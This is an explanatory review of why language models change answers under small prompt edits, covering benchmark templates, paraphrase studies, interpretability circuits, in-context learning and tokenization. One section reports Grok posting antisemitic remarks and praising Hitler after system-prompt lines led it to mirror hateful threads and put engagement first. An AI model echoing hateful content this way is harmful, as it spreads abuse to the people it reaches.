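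A judge model is also a language model with a prompt, so its verdicts may depend on how that prompt is worded. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two equivalent grading prompts led to the same choice between responses on only seven or eight questions out of ten. Hua and colleagues' judge had the easier task of checking replies against known answers. The human markers mostly agreed with it, and replacing it with GPT-4o-mini hardly changed the results on ARC-Challenge.

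### Stable averages and stable answers

For the human check, three students marked one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. On 73% of the questions, the answer was right under every template or wrong under every template. Hua and colleagues take this as further evidence that templates have little effect on correctness. But the mark changed at least once on the other 27% of the questions, and on 48% of the GPQA Diamond questions.

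These percentages make the answers look less stable than they are from one prompt to the next, because a single odd result out of 12 is enough to break the agreement. The paper also reports Fleiss' kappa, an agreement score on which one is perfect and zero is chance, and this gives a limit on the share of marks that differ between two templates:

share that differ = (1 − κ) · 2p(1 − p)

Here *p* is the proportion of right answers, and the expression is largest when *p* is one half. The reported kappa of 0.81 overall therefore means that at most 9% of marks differ between two templates on average. For GPQA Diamond, where kappa is 0.67, the limit is 16%. Some of the agreement is on wrong answers. The 88% for SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, comes from GPT-4.1-mini, which got only about 16% of such questions right in another study.

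Marks can change this often without much effect on the average. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, roughly the size of ARC-Challenge, and a new template changes the mark on 5% of them. If each of those 50 changes is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, the typical net change is √50, or about seven questions, which moves the score by 0.7 points. Gemma's scores have a standard deviation of half a point across templates, so two templates typically differ by 0.5 × √2, also about 0.7 points. Gemma's steady average is therefore compatible with 5% of marks changing with each new template.

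In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes directly. They paraphrased the questions themselves, whereas Hua and colleagues had changed only the template around them. They tested 13 models, which answered in free text with deterministic decoding. They graded factual answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and treated equivalent numbers such as 0.25 and 1/4 as the same, so rigid matching is unlikely to explain much of what they found.

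Average accuracy typically changed by 0 to 5%. But on up to 23% of questions, the grade for the original wording differed from the most common grade across all wordings, and up to 47% of questions received conflicting grades or answers. On TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, GPT-3.5 scored 52.3% with the original questions and 52.7% using each question's most common grade, even though the two grades differed on 16.5% of questions. Some of these differences may be harmless, because the grade also changes when a model declines to answer instead of guessing.

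Gains and losses did not cancel out everywhere. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, all 13 models lost between 3.3 and 6.4 points on average across the wordings. Such a consistent drop suggests that something was wrong with the paraphrases or special about the originals. People who checked about 1,250 of the paraphrases confirmed that 92 to 98% asked exactly the same thing as the originals, so faulty paraphrases could account for much of the loss. Faghih and colleagues report that stricter checks did not change their conclusions.

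Two other studies also found that rewording a question can change a model's answer. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), models gave more than one answer to an average of 15 to 30% of multiple-choice questions across six wordings of each question. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four models that answer questions about pathology slides. Paraphrasing changed 8 to 23% of their answers but had no detectable effect on their accuracy.

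### The separators again

The objection about scoring does apply to the study in which Su and colleagues changed the character between worked examples. They scored the open models by log-likelihood and didn't use a judge model for any model, so they probably missed many right answers. On ARC-Challenge, Llama-3.1-8B scored 42 to 48% in their tests and 83% when Hua and colleagues used a judge model. For Gemma-2-9B, the scores were 59 to 70% and 90%. The prompts also differed, so scoring may not explain the whole gap.

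Scoring is unlikely to explain all of the separator's effect either. In a lookup task, where the model had to find a key among the examples and return its value, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy ranged from 0 to 95% depending on the separator. The right key also had about 25% more influence on the model's output when the separator was a line break instead of a space. Adding a line that named the separator raised Qwen's average on MMLU from 49.7% to 63.9% without changing the scoring rule, so part of the sensitivity probably came from the vagueness of the original prompt.

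### Prompts that never state the task

Pecher and colleagues tested this explanation on three text-sorting tasks and four multiple-choice tests, using base and instruction-trained versions of five small open models. For every task, they compared ten minimal prompts with ten that stated the task and the permitted answers. A typical minimal prompt is a film review followed by "All in all, the film was", a style that dates back to the paper that introduced GPT-3.

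Most people would continue that sentence with a word like "dull" or "wonderful", but log-likelihood scoring compares the probabilities of "positive" and "negative". With minimal prompts, the probabilities of such labels lay between about 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³¹. The vague prompt and the scoring method together therefore made the recorded answer depend on tiny differences between the probabilities of words the model was almost certain not to write.

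On the multiple-choice tests, scores varied by 20 to 30% on average with minimal prompts, but by only 2 to 3% with full instructions. Average accuracy rose by only about 3%, so the main benefit was consistency. Adding two worked examples for each possible answer was the most reliable way to reduce this variation across models and tasks. It helped even with minimal prompts, presumably because the examples showed what the task was. Instruction-trained models given examples and clear instructions showed little of the original sensitivity.

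Some of the sensitivity remained. On AG News, where the task is to sort news stories into four topics, all the models did worse with instructions than with minimal prompts. Instructions also lowered the scores of two Llama models, one older and one smaller, on the text-sorting tasks, and in several cases the results became more variable. Most of these failures involved base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions.

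Pecher and colleagues also trained a separate classifier to predict the right answer from the model's internal activity. On multiple-choice questions, the classifier was about 10% less accurate when the model had received a minimal prompt. This means the vague wording affected how the model processed the question as well as the form of its reply, so a better scoring rule would not fully solve the problem. The experiment doesn't show how much the smallest edits to a clear prompt matter, because Pecher and colleagues rewrote whole prompts rather than changing single words or characters.

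The critics have shown that a spread of tens of points is weak evidence of an unstable model unless the researchers used a sound scoring rule and a prompt that stated the task. They have not shown that individual answers are stable, and Hua and colleagues' own human check indicates that many are not. There is still evidence of unstable answers under better scoring, though much of it comes from models released in 2025 or earlier and depends on imperfect paraphrases. Many users also write vague prompts, so the problem remains for them even when vagueness is the cause.

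### The same rewordings, given to people

Survey researchers documented decades ago that equivalent questions with different wording can also produce different distributions of answers from people. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) compares its results to theirs. In that study, rearranging the clauses of a prompt shifted a model's labels by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other phrasings, while replacing words with synonyms made no significant difference.

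To compare people and models fairly, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, gave the same instruction changes to five open models and to paid annotators. The task was to rate how offensive a text was or name the emotion in it. They measured how far each change moved the distribution of answers, on a scale where zero means no change. The average was 0.32 for people and 0.22 for models. The higher figure may not mean that people are more sensitive, because the study had only ten human answers per item, compared with 100 from each model, and small samples differ more by chance.

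The variation between types of edit is more informative. The standard deviation of the distances was 0.03 for people and 0.14 for models, so the type of edit made much more difference for models. Changing the rating labels shifted the responses of both. Typing errors and reversing the order of the labels shifted people's responses less than models', although each had a statistically significant effect on people in one of the two tasks. Adding a request to take care affected people more than models.

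Li and colleagues report that *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) found commercial models sensitive to changes that barely affect people. The direction of the effects can also differ between models and people. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that models favoured the option labelled "A" even when its position was random, whereas people tend to favour whichever option comes first.

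Only some models are more sensitive than people. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 people the same choices between gambles, varying the order of the options and whether the wording described gains or losses. Conversational models reacted more strongly than people to both changes. Reasoning models, which had extra training in mathematical reasoning, hardly reacted to either. Comparisons between versions of the same open models suggested that this training was the main cause of the difference.

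In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) gave six models the classic choice between a certain outcome and a gamble. The certain outcome can be described as saving 200 of 600 people or as letting 400 die. The models, all answering without a reasoning step, chose the certain option 27 to 79 percentage points less often when the wording described losses. The gap was 19 points among students who had read little or nothing beyond the scenario. This comparison is rough because the students saw gains and losses in different scenarios and always in the same order.

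When the models could read two short cards about the options, the gap shrank in all six, and for GPT-4.1 it fell from 62 to 11 points. This is consistent with wording mattering most when a prompt contains little other information. But most of the cards favoured the certain option, and the format of the prompt also changed, so the information may not explain the whole drop.

These human studies compare groups, and Li and colleagues showed each annotator only one version of a task. The studies therefore provide little evidence of how often the same person would change an answer after a rewording, which is the figure to compare with a model's flip rate.

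Vague instructions cause trouble for people as well. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) classified political texts themselves and had 13 models do the same using the same written rules. When they clarified the vague rules for one task, agreement among the three researchers rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where zero is chance and one is perfect. Practice may explain some of that improvement, because the researchers had already seen the texts. The models had no such practice, and most of the recent ones also agreed more with the researchers under the clearer rules, though two small older models did worse with the longer rules. Across the 14 studies the researchers replicated, small prompt changes altered most models' classifications more on texts that the human readers had disagreed about.

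## How does one word change a model's interpretation of the rest?

*Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) cites an estimate that about 80% of English words have several related meanings. A language model has to work out the intended meaning from the surrounding words. Researchers have traced parts of this process inside models, and their experiments help explain why changing one word can alter a model's interpretation of a whole prompt.

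### How "bank" gets its meaning

The network represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. The starting vector for "bank" is the same whether the sentence is about fishing or money, so it carries a mixture of both meanings. It then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, units called attention heads compare "bank" with the tokens before it and add information from the most relevant ones. For a single head, the update is

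x → x + Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ

Here *x* is the vector for "bank", aⱼ is the head's weight on token *j*, and vⱼ is the information the head takes from that token. The weights add up to one. If "fishing" has a large weight, the sum moves the vector towards the riverside meaning. The updated vector is then used to compute the vectors of later tokens, so a different cue changes what all of them receive from "bank".

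Models like OpenAI's early GPT-2 read from left to right, so a word can only affect the tokens after it. Haber and Poesio (2021), in *Patterns of Lexical Ambiguity in Contextualised Language Models*, encountered this limit with sentences such as "The newspaper fired its editor in chief" and "The newspaper got wet from the rain". GPT-2 produced identical vectors for "newspaper" in both, because the sentences differ only after that word. In such cases, the model can only distinguish the two meanings at later tokens.

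*Racing Thoughts* (Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun, 2024) studied when each step happens in Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model. In a typical prompt, someone holding a fishing rod sees a bank, and the question is "Is it a geographical feature?" A second version asks whether it is a financial institution. The model had to answer both versions correctly, which it would do 25% of the time by guessing.

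Blocking attention to the fishing rod in the early layers lowered accuracy, but blocking it from about halfway through the network made no difference. Attention from the question to "bank" peaked in the middle layers. By about layer 20, converting the last token's vector directly into logits showed which answer the model was going to give.

Errors can arise if the question's tokens take in information from "bank" before the model has resolved the word's meaning. Lepori and colleagues compare this to a race condition, a software fault in which parallel processes finish in the wrong order. The model made almost no mistakes on prompts without extra text, but when the researchers put up to five random Wikipedia sentences around the cue, accuracy fell sharply and the right meaning emerged in later layers.

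They then copied the vector for "bank" from a later layer into an earlier one, and accuracy rose. Random changes to the vector helped much less. In at least some failures, then, the model had found the right meaning in too late a layer to use it when processing the question. The size of the gain is hard to interpret because the researchers tried many pairs of layers for each question and counted a success if any pair worked.

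### An ability that appears early in training

Rivière and Trott studied when this ability appears, using Pythia, a family of open models whose developers saved copies throughout training. For pairs such as "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb", they measured the distance between the two vectors for "lamb" and checked how well the distances predicted people's ratings of how related the meanings were. In the smallest model, with 14 million parameters, the distances explained 15% of the variation in ratings, compared with 60% in the best model, with 6.9 billion. The benchmark, based on agreement among people, was 64%.

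The scores jumped at steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 143,000, after the models had been trained on 2.1 and 4.2 billion tokens. After the second jump, about 1.4% of the way through training, the smallest model was near its final score, while the larger ones kept improving.

In the smallest model, two heads began to link "lamb" to the word before it at around the same time. One of them eventually gave that word 76% of its attention on average. But in phrases like "friendly sort of lamb", this head attended mainly to "of", so it had mostly learned to attend to the previous word, while the other head still attended to "friendly". A model with 410 million parameters had several heads that identified the cue in different positions and grammatical roles.

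Disabling the two heads clearly hurt the smallest model. In the larger one, disabling six heads had about a thirtieth of the effect, and no detectable effect in its best layer. Other heads in the larger model probably perform the same function. This redundancy may make larger models less dependent on the exact position of a cue, though the larger model tested here, with 410 million parameters, is still very small by current standards.

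How far a vector moves also depends on how different the meanings are. In BERT Large, a 2018 model from Google, Haber and Poesio found an average similarity of 0.44 between vectors for unrelated meanings of a word, such as a match that burns and a match that ends in a draw. Related meanings, such as a newspaper as an object and as a company, had a similarity of 0.72, slightly below the 0.79 for the same meaning. People's average similarity ratings were further apart, at 0.17, 0.73 and 0.89.

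### A circuit that chooses between two names

Researchers have mapped one case in unusual detail. GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" should change the answer to "John". The answer depends on one word, as in a Winograd schema, but the simple rule of choosing the name that appears only once is enough to find it.

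Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found a circuit of 26 heads that carries out this rule. They ran the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, then replaced one head's output in the first run with its output from the second. If the gap between the logits for "Mary" and "John" shrank, that head had been helping. They worked backwards from the output in this way and found three main steps:

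1. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has appeared before and record where.
2. At the final "to", other heads pick up this record and steer attention away from both mentions of "John".
3. At the same position, a last group of heads attends to the remaining name, "Mary", and copies it to the output.

If the second name is changed to "Mary", the record points to the first "Mary" instead, and the same heads should copy "John". The correct name had a higher logit than the other in 99.3% of cases, with an average gap of 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1. Swapping the name therefore has to reverse this gap, a change of about 7 logits, compared with half a logit for deleting "and" in the example from Jiang and colleagues.

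The map is incomplete. When the researchers disabled every head outside the circuit, the circuit produced only 87% of the original gap. When they disabled the heads that copy the name, other heads did the copying instead, and the gap fell by only 5%. They also found combinations of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently.

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) also uses this task as a test case and reports that GPT-2 small gets 79.7% of such sentences right. The figure is presumably lower than 99.3% because the correct name has to score higher than every other token, including words like "the", not just the other name.

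### Tracing concepts in a commercial model

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) extended this kind of work to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. They trained a more readable substitute for part of the network, with 30 million features that often correspond to recognizable concepts, and traced how these features influence one another and the output.

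Changing one word in a prompt can change a model's answer through a concept that the prompt never mentions. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, one model answers "Austin", partly through its features for Texas. If "Oakland" replaces "Dallas", features for California lead to "Sacramento". Researchers kept "Dallas" in the prompt but suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento".

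Other words determine which operation the model performs. When the model had to give the opposite of "small", Lindsey and colleagues replaced its features for antonyms with features for synonyms. The model then gave a synonym in English, French and Chinese, although the new features came from an English prompt. The researchers had to raise these features to about four times their usual strength before the output changed, which suggests the features are only part of the mechanism.

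Changing a surname can change whether the model answers a question. For example, it answers that Michael Jordan plays basketball, but outputs an apology when asked about the unknown Michael Batkin. Features for declining to answer are active by default, and features for a familiar name suppress them.

Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it can't show how a word redirects attention, which is the central step in the GPT-2 circuit.

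### From words to tasks

A prompt can also be ambiguous about what the task is. In in-context learning, a model picks up a task from instructions or examples in the prompt, without any change to its parameters. One explanation is that the model infers which of many possible tasks it faces. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the ideal prediction as an average over tasks:

P(answer | prompt) = Σₜ P(answer | task t, prompt) · P(task t | prompt)

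The model's prediction is an average of the predictions for each possible task, weighted by how probable each task is given the prompt. By Bayes' rule, a new word multiplies the odds between two tasks by its likelihood ratio, which is the word's probability under one task divided by its probability under the other. The same ratio defines a proportionate reaction to an edit.

Suppose the prompt so far is 9 times as likely to be a request for a summary as for a translation. The next word is 100 times as likely to appear in a translation request as in a summary request. The odds of translation become 100 to 9, so its probability rises from 0.10 to 100/109, or about 0.92. The same word has less effect if the rest of the prompt makes the task clearer.

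| Odds on A before the word | Probability of B before | Probability of B after |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | 10% | 92% |
| 99 to 1 | 1% | 50% |
| 999 to 1 | 0.1% | 9% |

Each piece of evidence in a prompt adds to a running total of log-odds, and the probability of an interpretation is an S-shaped function of that total. Adding one unit of evidence centred on even odds raises the probability by 24 points, but adding one centred on 99% raises it by only about one point. A prompt that leaves the model near even odds is therefore sensitive to small changes even if the model updates perfectly. Full instructions may move the model away from even odds, which may help explain why they made models so much steadier in the tests by Pecher and colleagues.

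An example helps identify the task only if it fits some possible tasks better than others. In an experiment with arithmetic tasks, *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) used the example of zero and zero giving zero, which fits addition, subtraction and multiplication equally well, so repeating it would never reveal the task. Two and three giving five fits only addition, and each example of that kind added a steady amount of evidence.

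Language models show a similar S-curve as examples accumulate, according to *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), but later examples count for less. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) uses a similar model of belief and gives the number of examples at which it tips:

N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α))

Here *b* is the starting log odds on the task, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α, between zero and one, sets how quickly further examples lose value. With starting odds of 9 to 1 against (*b* = −2.2), γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the tipping point is 4.8, so the fifth example would raise the odds above even.

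### What a task looks like inside the model

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* that a small number of attention heads carry a compact representation of the task that a set of examples demonstrates. Adding up the outputs of these heads produces a function vector. When the researchers added this vector to the model's activations as it processed ordinary text or a prompt with no examples, the model often carried out the task. For instance, a vector for opposites would make a model more likely to continue "small:" with "large".

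The effects were strong in the middle layers, where Lindsey and colleagues also found the features for antonyms and synonyms. Todd and colleagues could sometimes add two function vectors together to trigger a new, more complex task. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) explains a related idea, the task vector, in which the model first forms a representation of the task and then applies it to the new question. On either account, a word that changes the task representation can change everything the model does with the question.

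The representation does not seem to stay active throughout the prompt. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that both kinds of vector tend to work only when researchers take them from certain tokens, such as the colon before an answer. The researchers could not get function vectors to work at all on Google's Gemma 3 models.

These vectors also do not show that a model weighs probabilities, although *Belief Dynamics* provides some support for a connection. Adding a vector that represented a behaviour shifted the S-curve, so that the model needed fewer examples to adopt the behaviour. Subtracting the vector had the opposite effect. Both results are what we would expect if the vector changed the starting odds.

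### Is it really Bayesian?

The Bayesian account is easiest to test in small networks trained on a known mixture of tasks, because researchers can calculate the ideal answer. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) trained a network on two families of equations, and the network's predictions nearly matched the ideal ones after three or four examples. The same check is impossible for a commercial model because nobody has a comparable list of the tasks in its training text. The book *From Approximation to Emergence* says that a model does not explicitly run Bayes' rule when it answers. On this view, training has produced a shortcut that gives similar results.

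The rival explanation in *Belief or Circuitry?* is that models match patterns by copying recent tokens. Some heads in the GPT-2 circuit can do this: if B followed A earlier in the text, they make B more likely after the next A. Copying would also improve with more examples, so an S-curve is weak evidence for Bayesian inference. *Belief or Circuitry?* proposes a more telling test that checks whether a model needs more evidence before it adopts a more complex hypothesis, since simple copying gives no reason to expect that.

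The formatting results are hard to explain with a strict Bayesian account. In tests by Su and colleagues, changing the character between worked examples moved scores by tens of points, though that character carries almost no information about the task. A defender could reply that question marks rarely separate examples in training text, so the model may not recognize the list as a list. That may be right for some characters, but this reasoning also makes the account harder to refute, because almost any effect could reflect some regularity in the training text. The Bayesian account seems more useful as a standard for how much a word should matter than as a description of what the model computes.

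### Grok in July 2025

A system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before a user's message, can shift a deployed model's behaviour in the same way. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that a software update the night before had brought back old instructions. The instructions were active for 16 hours. xAI said the cause was independent of the underlying language model.

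*Groks instructies*, a website that reproduces the statement, lists 11 added lines. xAI ran experiments that included removing parts of the instructions, then blamed three of those lines. One told Grok to "tell it like it is" and not to fear offending "people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and "reflect that in your response". The third asked it to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging, without repeating the post.

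According to xAI, these lines made Grok put engaging the user ahead of its "core values" and follow the lead of earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones. This fits the idea that the lines switched Grok to a different task. An instruction to match a post's tone is harmless when the post is about football, but when the post is extremist, it makes Grok more likely to treat echoing the author as its task. xAI did not blame the line that called Grok "maximally based" (slang for unapologetically opinionated), even though that line looks more provocative than advice about tone.

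The statement gives no results from xAI's tests, so outsiders can't tell how much each line mattered or whether one would have been enough. The company had also changed Grok's published prompt the weekend before. PolitiFact reports that the new version told Grok not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* links the offensive posts to that instruction, which is not among the three lines that xAI blamed.

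In a more systematic test described in the same article, *The New York Times* gave Grok the system prompts from different dates and asked it 41 political questions. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer with the May prompt but named the left with the 6 July prompt. By 11 July, answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right. But FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) notes that about a third had moved to the left.

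### When a switch is unwarranted

Models use context partly by switching sharply when a word changes, as they must when "John" becomes "Mary" or someone adds "not". To show that a switch is unwarranted, researchers need evidence that the edit caused it and had no bearing on the correct answer.

Wang and colleagues added "Mary had a good day" before the sentence in which John gives away a bottle of milk. The addition is no reason to think that John gave the milk to himself, but the share of cases in which the model preferred "John" as the recipient rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. Its average preference for "Mary" over "John" fell from 3.55 to 1.23 logits. The circuit relies on only one name being repeated, which suggests why repeating "Mary" as well had this effect. When the researchers added a sentence that mentioned John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the extra length was not the cause.

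A familiar name can lead a model to answer a question instead of declining, even though a name's familiarity is poor evidence that the model can identify that person's papers. Claude 3.5 Haiku credited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with a well-known paper that he did not write. Lindsey and colleagues looked inside the model and found that features for a familiar name were weakly active, which held back the features for declining. When they suppressed the familiar-name features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

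Tasks with a fixed answer allow a simpler check. Kim and colleagues ask models whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, using prompts that emphasize one of these relations. They then measure how much more often the model chooses the emphasized label:

bias shift = P(label | prompt that emphasizes it) − P(label | neutral prompt)

The two sentences stay the same, so the right label does too. Unless the emphasis corrects earlier mistakes, any shift is unwarranted.

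Grok's replies can't be checked against such an answer key, and neither can a safety test whose result depends on one line about shutdown. In both cases, the best evidence would come from removing one line at a time, running each version many times, and checking whether the behaviour goes beyond a reasonable reading of the line.

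## Why do edits that carry no meaning still change the answer?

An extra space gives a model no reason to read a question differently. But it does change the numbers that pass through the network, and with them the logits. Whether the answer changes as well depends on the margin. Suppose a model is choosing between A and B, and A's logit is 0.2 higher. The probability of A is then

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.2)) ≈ 0.55

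An edit that moves the gap from 0.2 to −0.2 lowers the probability of A from 55% to 45%. With greedy decoding, the answer changes from always A to always B. If the gap had started at 4, the same shift of 0.4 would have lowered the probability of A from 98.2% to 97.3%, and the answer would have stayed the same.

*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026), a study of image classifiers, proves a general version of this. An edit can change the leading answer only if

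margin ≤ |change in the leader's logit| + largest |change in a rival's logit|

An edit changes the model's top choice only if the fall in the leading option's logit and the rise in a rival's add up to at least the gap between them. At least one of the two logits must therefore move by half the gap or more. This holds for any network, including a language model. A shift that large doesn't guarantee a new answer, because all the logits may move in the same direction.

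### Answers that were nearly tied

Researchers can test the role of the margin without editing the prompt. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran identical prompts through the same models in two 16-bit number formats, which round the network's calculations slightly differently. With TinyLlama, a small open model, the two formats produced different text on 59 of 100 arithmetic problems. The median margin at the first token that differed was about 0.00001, compared with 5.9 at matched points in the replies that agreed. In 30 of the 59 cases, one format had rounded the two leading logits to the same number. Rounding errors inside the network were similar in size whether or not the token changed, so the margin determined whether they changed it.

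Rounding moved a typical logit by only about 0.026. Deleting the word "and" in the example from Jiang and colleagues moved the gap by roughly half a logit, so a trivial edit can change an answer whose margin is much too wide for rounding to change.

Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, looked for the same pattern with edited prompts. They removed accents or apostrophes from French questions, or added typing errors, and gave the edited questions to six open models. For each model, they sorted the questions it had originally answered correctly by the gap between the probabilities of its top two answers. In all six models, the quarter of questions with the smallest gaps had the highest share of answers that became wrong, and that share rose with more edits. In one question, the
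task was to divide 30,000 by 10 and then by 10 again. After the researchers removed a few accents, Qwen3-14B still chose 300, though with a different probability. After another edit of the same kind, it chose a wrong answer.

Zhuo and colleagues also found, on CommonsenseQA, that a model's answers were less likely to change under new prompts when the model gave those answers a higher probability. *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?* (2023) reports that more effective prompts tend to lower sensitivity, as one would expect if a good prompt widens the margin.

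These patterns show which answers are at risk, but not what the edits do inside the network, because a near tie is the easiest result to overturn whatever the cause. They may also explain part of the advantage of larger models. In the French tests, Qwen3-32B lost less accuracy than Qwen3-14B, but the quality of its probabilities deteriorated more. Perhaps the edits disturbed the larger model just as much, but its wider margins kept more of its answers from changing.

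### Different spelling, different tokens

The change starts with the tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens. Developers usually build its vocabulary by repeatedly merging character sequences that often occur together. A common word therefore gets its own token, often including the preceding space, while the tokenizer splits a rare string into several. "Problem" may be one token, but "porblem" may be two or three. Swapping those two letters gives the network different starting vectors and, by adding tokens, moves every later token to a new position.

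A space at the end of a prompt can also change the answer. Many vocabularies have one token for "B" and another for "B" with a space in front of it. After "Answer:", the usual continuation is the token with the space. If the prompt already ends in a space, that space becomes a separate token, and the model has to continue with the bare letter. This sequence is rare in the training data because the tokenizer normally joins the space to the letter. This explanation works best for models that only continue a text. In a chat service, a marker separates the user's message from the reply, so the explanation fits Salinas and Morstatter's ChatGPT results less well.

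If rare sequences are the problem, common separators should work better than rare ones. Su and colleagues counted five of their separators in a public dataset used to train chat models. Line breaks made up 67% of the occurrences and semicolons less than 1%. On MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B scored 52% with line breaks and 39 to 40% with the other four, which fits the prediction. But the vertical bar was about twenty times as common as the semicolon and scored less than two points higher. The exclamation mark, an unusual separator that wasn't among the five, scored 48%. Meta also used a different dataset for Llama. Familiarity may explain why line breaks do well, but it doesn't explain much of the variation among the other characters.

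*perturber* (2026) describes a tool for making harmless edits automatically. In its tests on ARC-Challenge, the edits changed only the question and left the answer choices identical. Replacing words with easily confused ones changed around fifty answers on each model, with almost no net effect on accuracy. In the examples where a right answer turned wrong, a separate model had rated the edited question as equivalent in meaning to the original. The paper makes no claim about which surface property causes the harm. A misspelling changes the tokens, their number and their positions all at once, so a changed answer doesn't show which of these mattered.

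### Finding the right example

From the first layer on, different vectors lead to different attention. An attention head scores each token and converts the scores into weights with the same formula that turns logits into probabilities, so a small change in a score can have a large effect. Suppose one relevant token scores 2 higher than each of 20 others. It receives 27% of the attention. If an edit raises its lead to 3, it receives 50%.

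Su and colleagues looked for an effect like this in their task of finding a key and returning its value. They removed the tokens for a key, recorded how much the output changed, and compared the result for the right key with the average for the other keys. By this measure, the right key had 25% more influence when the separators were line breaks than when they were spaces. The difference was far too consistent to be chance, and they conclude that a good separator steers attention towards the relevant part of the prompt.

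That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment does not establish it. Su and colleagues' attention score measures the effect of removing a token, which includes its whole influence on the output, through attention and everything that follows. A model has to rely on the right key to return the right value, so the higher score may partly reflect the model's better accuracy with line breaks. A stronger test would copy the attention weights from the line-break version into the version with spaces and check whether the accuracy recovers. The comparison also covers only one model, one task and two separators.

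### A limit on the change in probability

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, try to explain sensitivity in general, without reference to any particular task. They take two prompts with the same meaning and compare the vectors h₀ and h₁ that the network produces for them at some layer. Let L(h) be the log probability of a particular next token, calculated from that vector by the remaining layers. The gradient *g* describes how fast L changes as each number in h₀ changes. For a small step, a first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the function as a straight line, gives

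L(h₁) − L(h₀) ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀)

The product on the right equals the length of *g*, times the distance between the two vectors, times the cosine of the angle between *g* and the step. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so

|L(h₁) − L(h₀)| ≤ ‖g‖ · ‖h₁ − h₀‖

to the same approximation. If the right-hand side were close to zero, the two prompts would have to give the token nearly the same probability.

Liu and Chu calculated both factors for 11 open models with up to 4 billion parameters, using the 12 prompt templates from Zhuo and colleagues. In a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, the distance grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but not enough to compensate, so the limit rose from layer to layer. The same happened in every model and dataset. For comparison, Liu and Chu trained an image classifier, which moved pictures of the same category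 closer together through most of its layers. They conclude that language models scatter prompts with the same meaning when they should cluster them.

The comparison is not quite fair because Liu and Chu scaled the image vectors to a length of one, so no two could be more than 2 apart. A distance of 70 is only possible without that scaling. Each layer of a language model adds something to the vector, which usually makes it longer. Two long vectors can be far apart even when they point in nearly the same direction, so growing distance is weak evidence of scattering.

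In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) avoid this problem by comparing predictions. They changed the names in 677 arithmetic problems or the way figures were written, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars". They then converted the vectors at each layer of three open models into next-token probabilities. The probabilities for the two versions of a problem stayed close when the answer stayed the same and diverged when a right answer became wrong. In Mistral-7B, the difference between versions was 1.7 times as large for changed answers as for stable ones at layer 4, and 9.9 times as large at the last layer.

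The last figure was bound to be high, because an answer can't change unless the final probabilities do. But the leading token also changed about two layers earlier, on average, in problems whose answers later turned wrong. The networks seem to amplify only some harmless edits and absorb many others. It is hard to predict which will happen. Given one problem whose answer changed and one whose answer didn't, a measure of how steadily the difference grew would pick out the changed one 56 to 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

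### Which edits move the representation most

Liu and Chu ranked edits by how far each moved the vector, since the gradient in the formula depends only on the original prompt. Typing errors usually moved it farthest, followed by formatting errors such as doubled spaces and random capitals, and then by synonyms. Liu and Chu attribute this order to tokenization, because a typing error breaks a word into unusual pieces while a synonym leaves most of the prompt's tokens unchanged.

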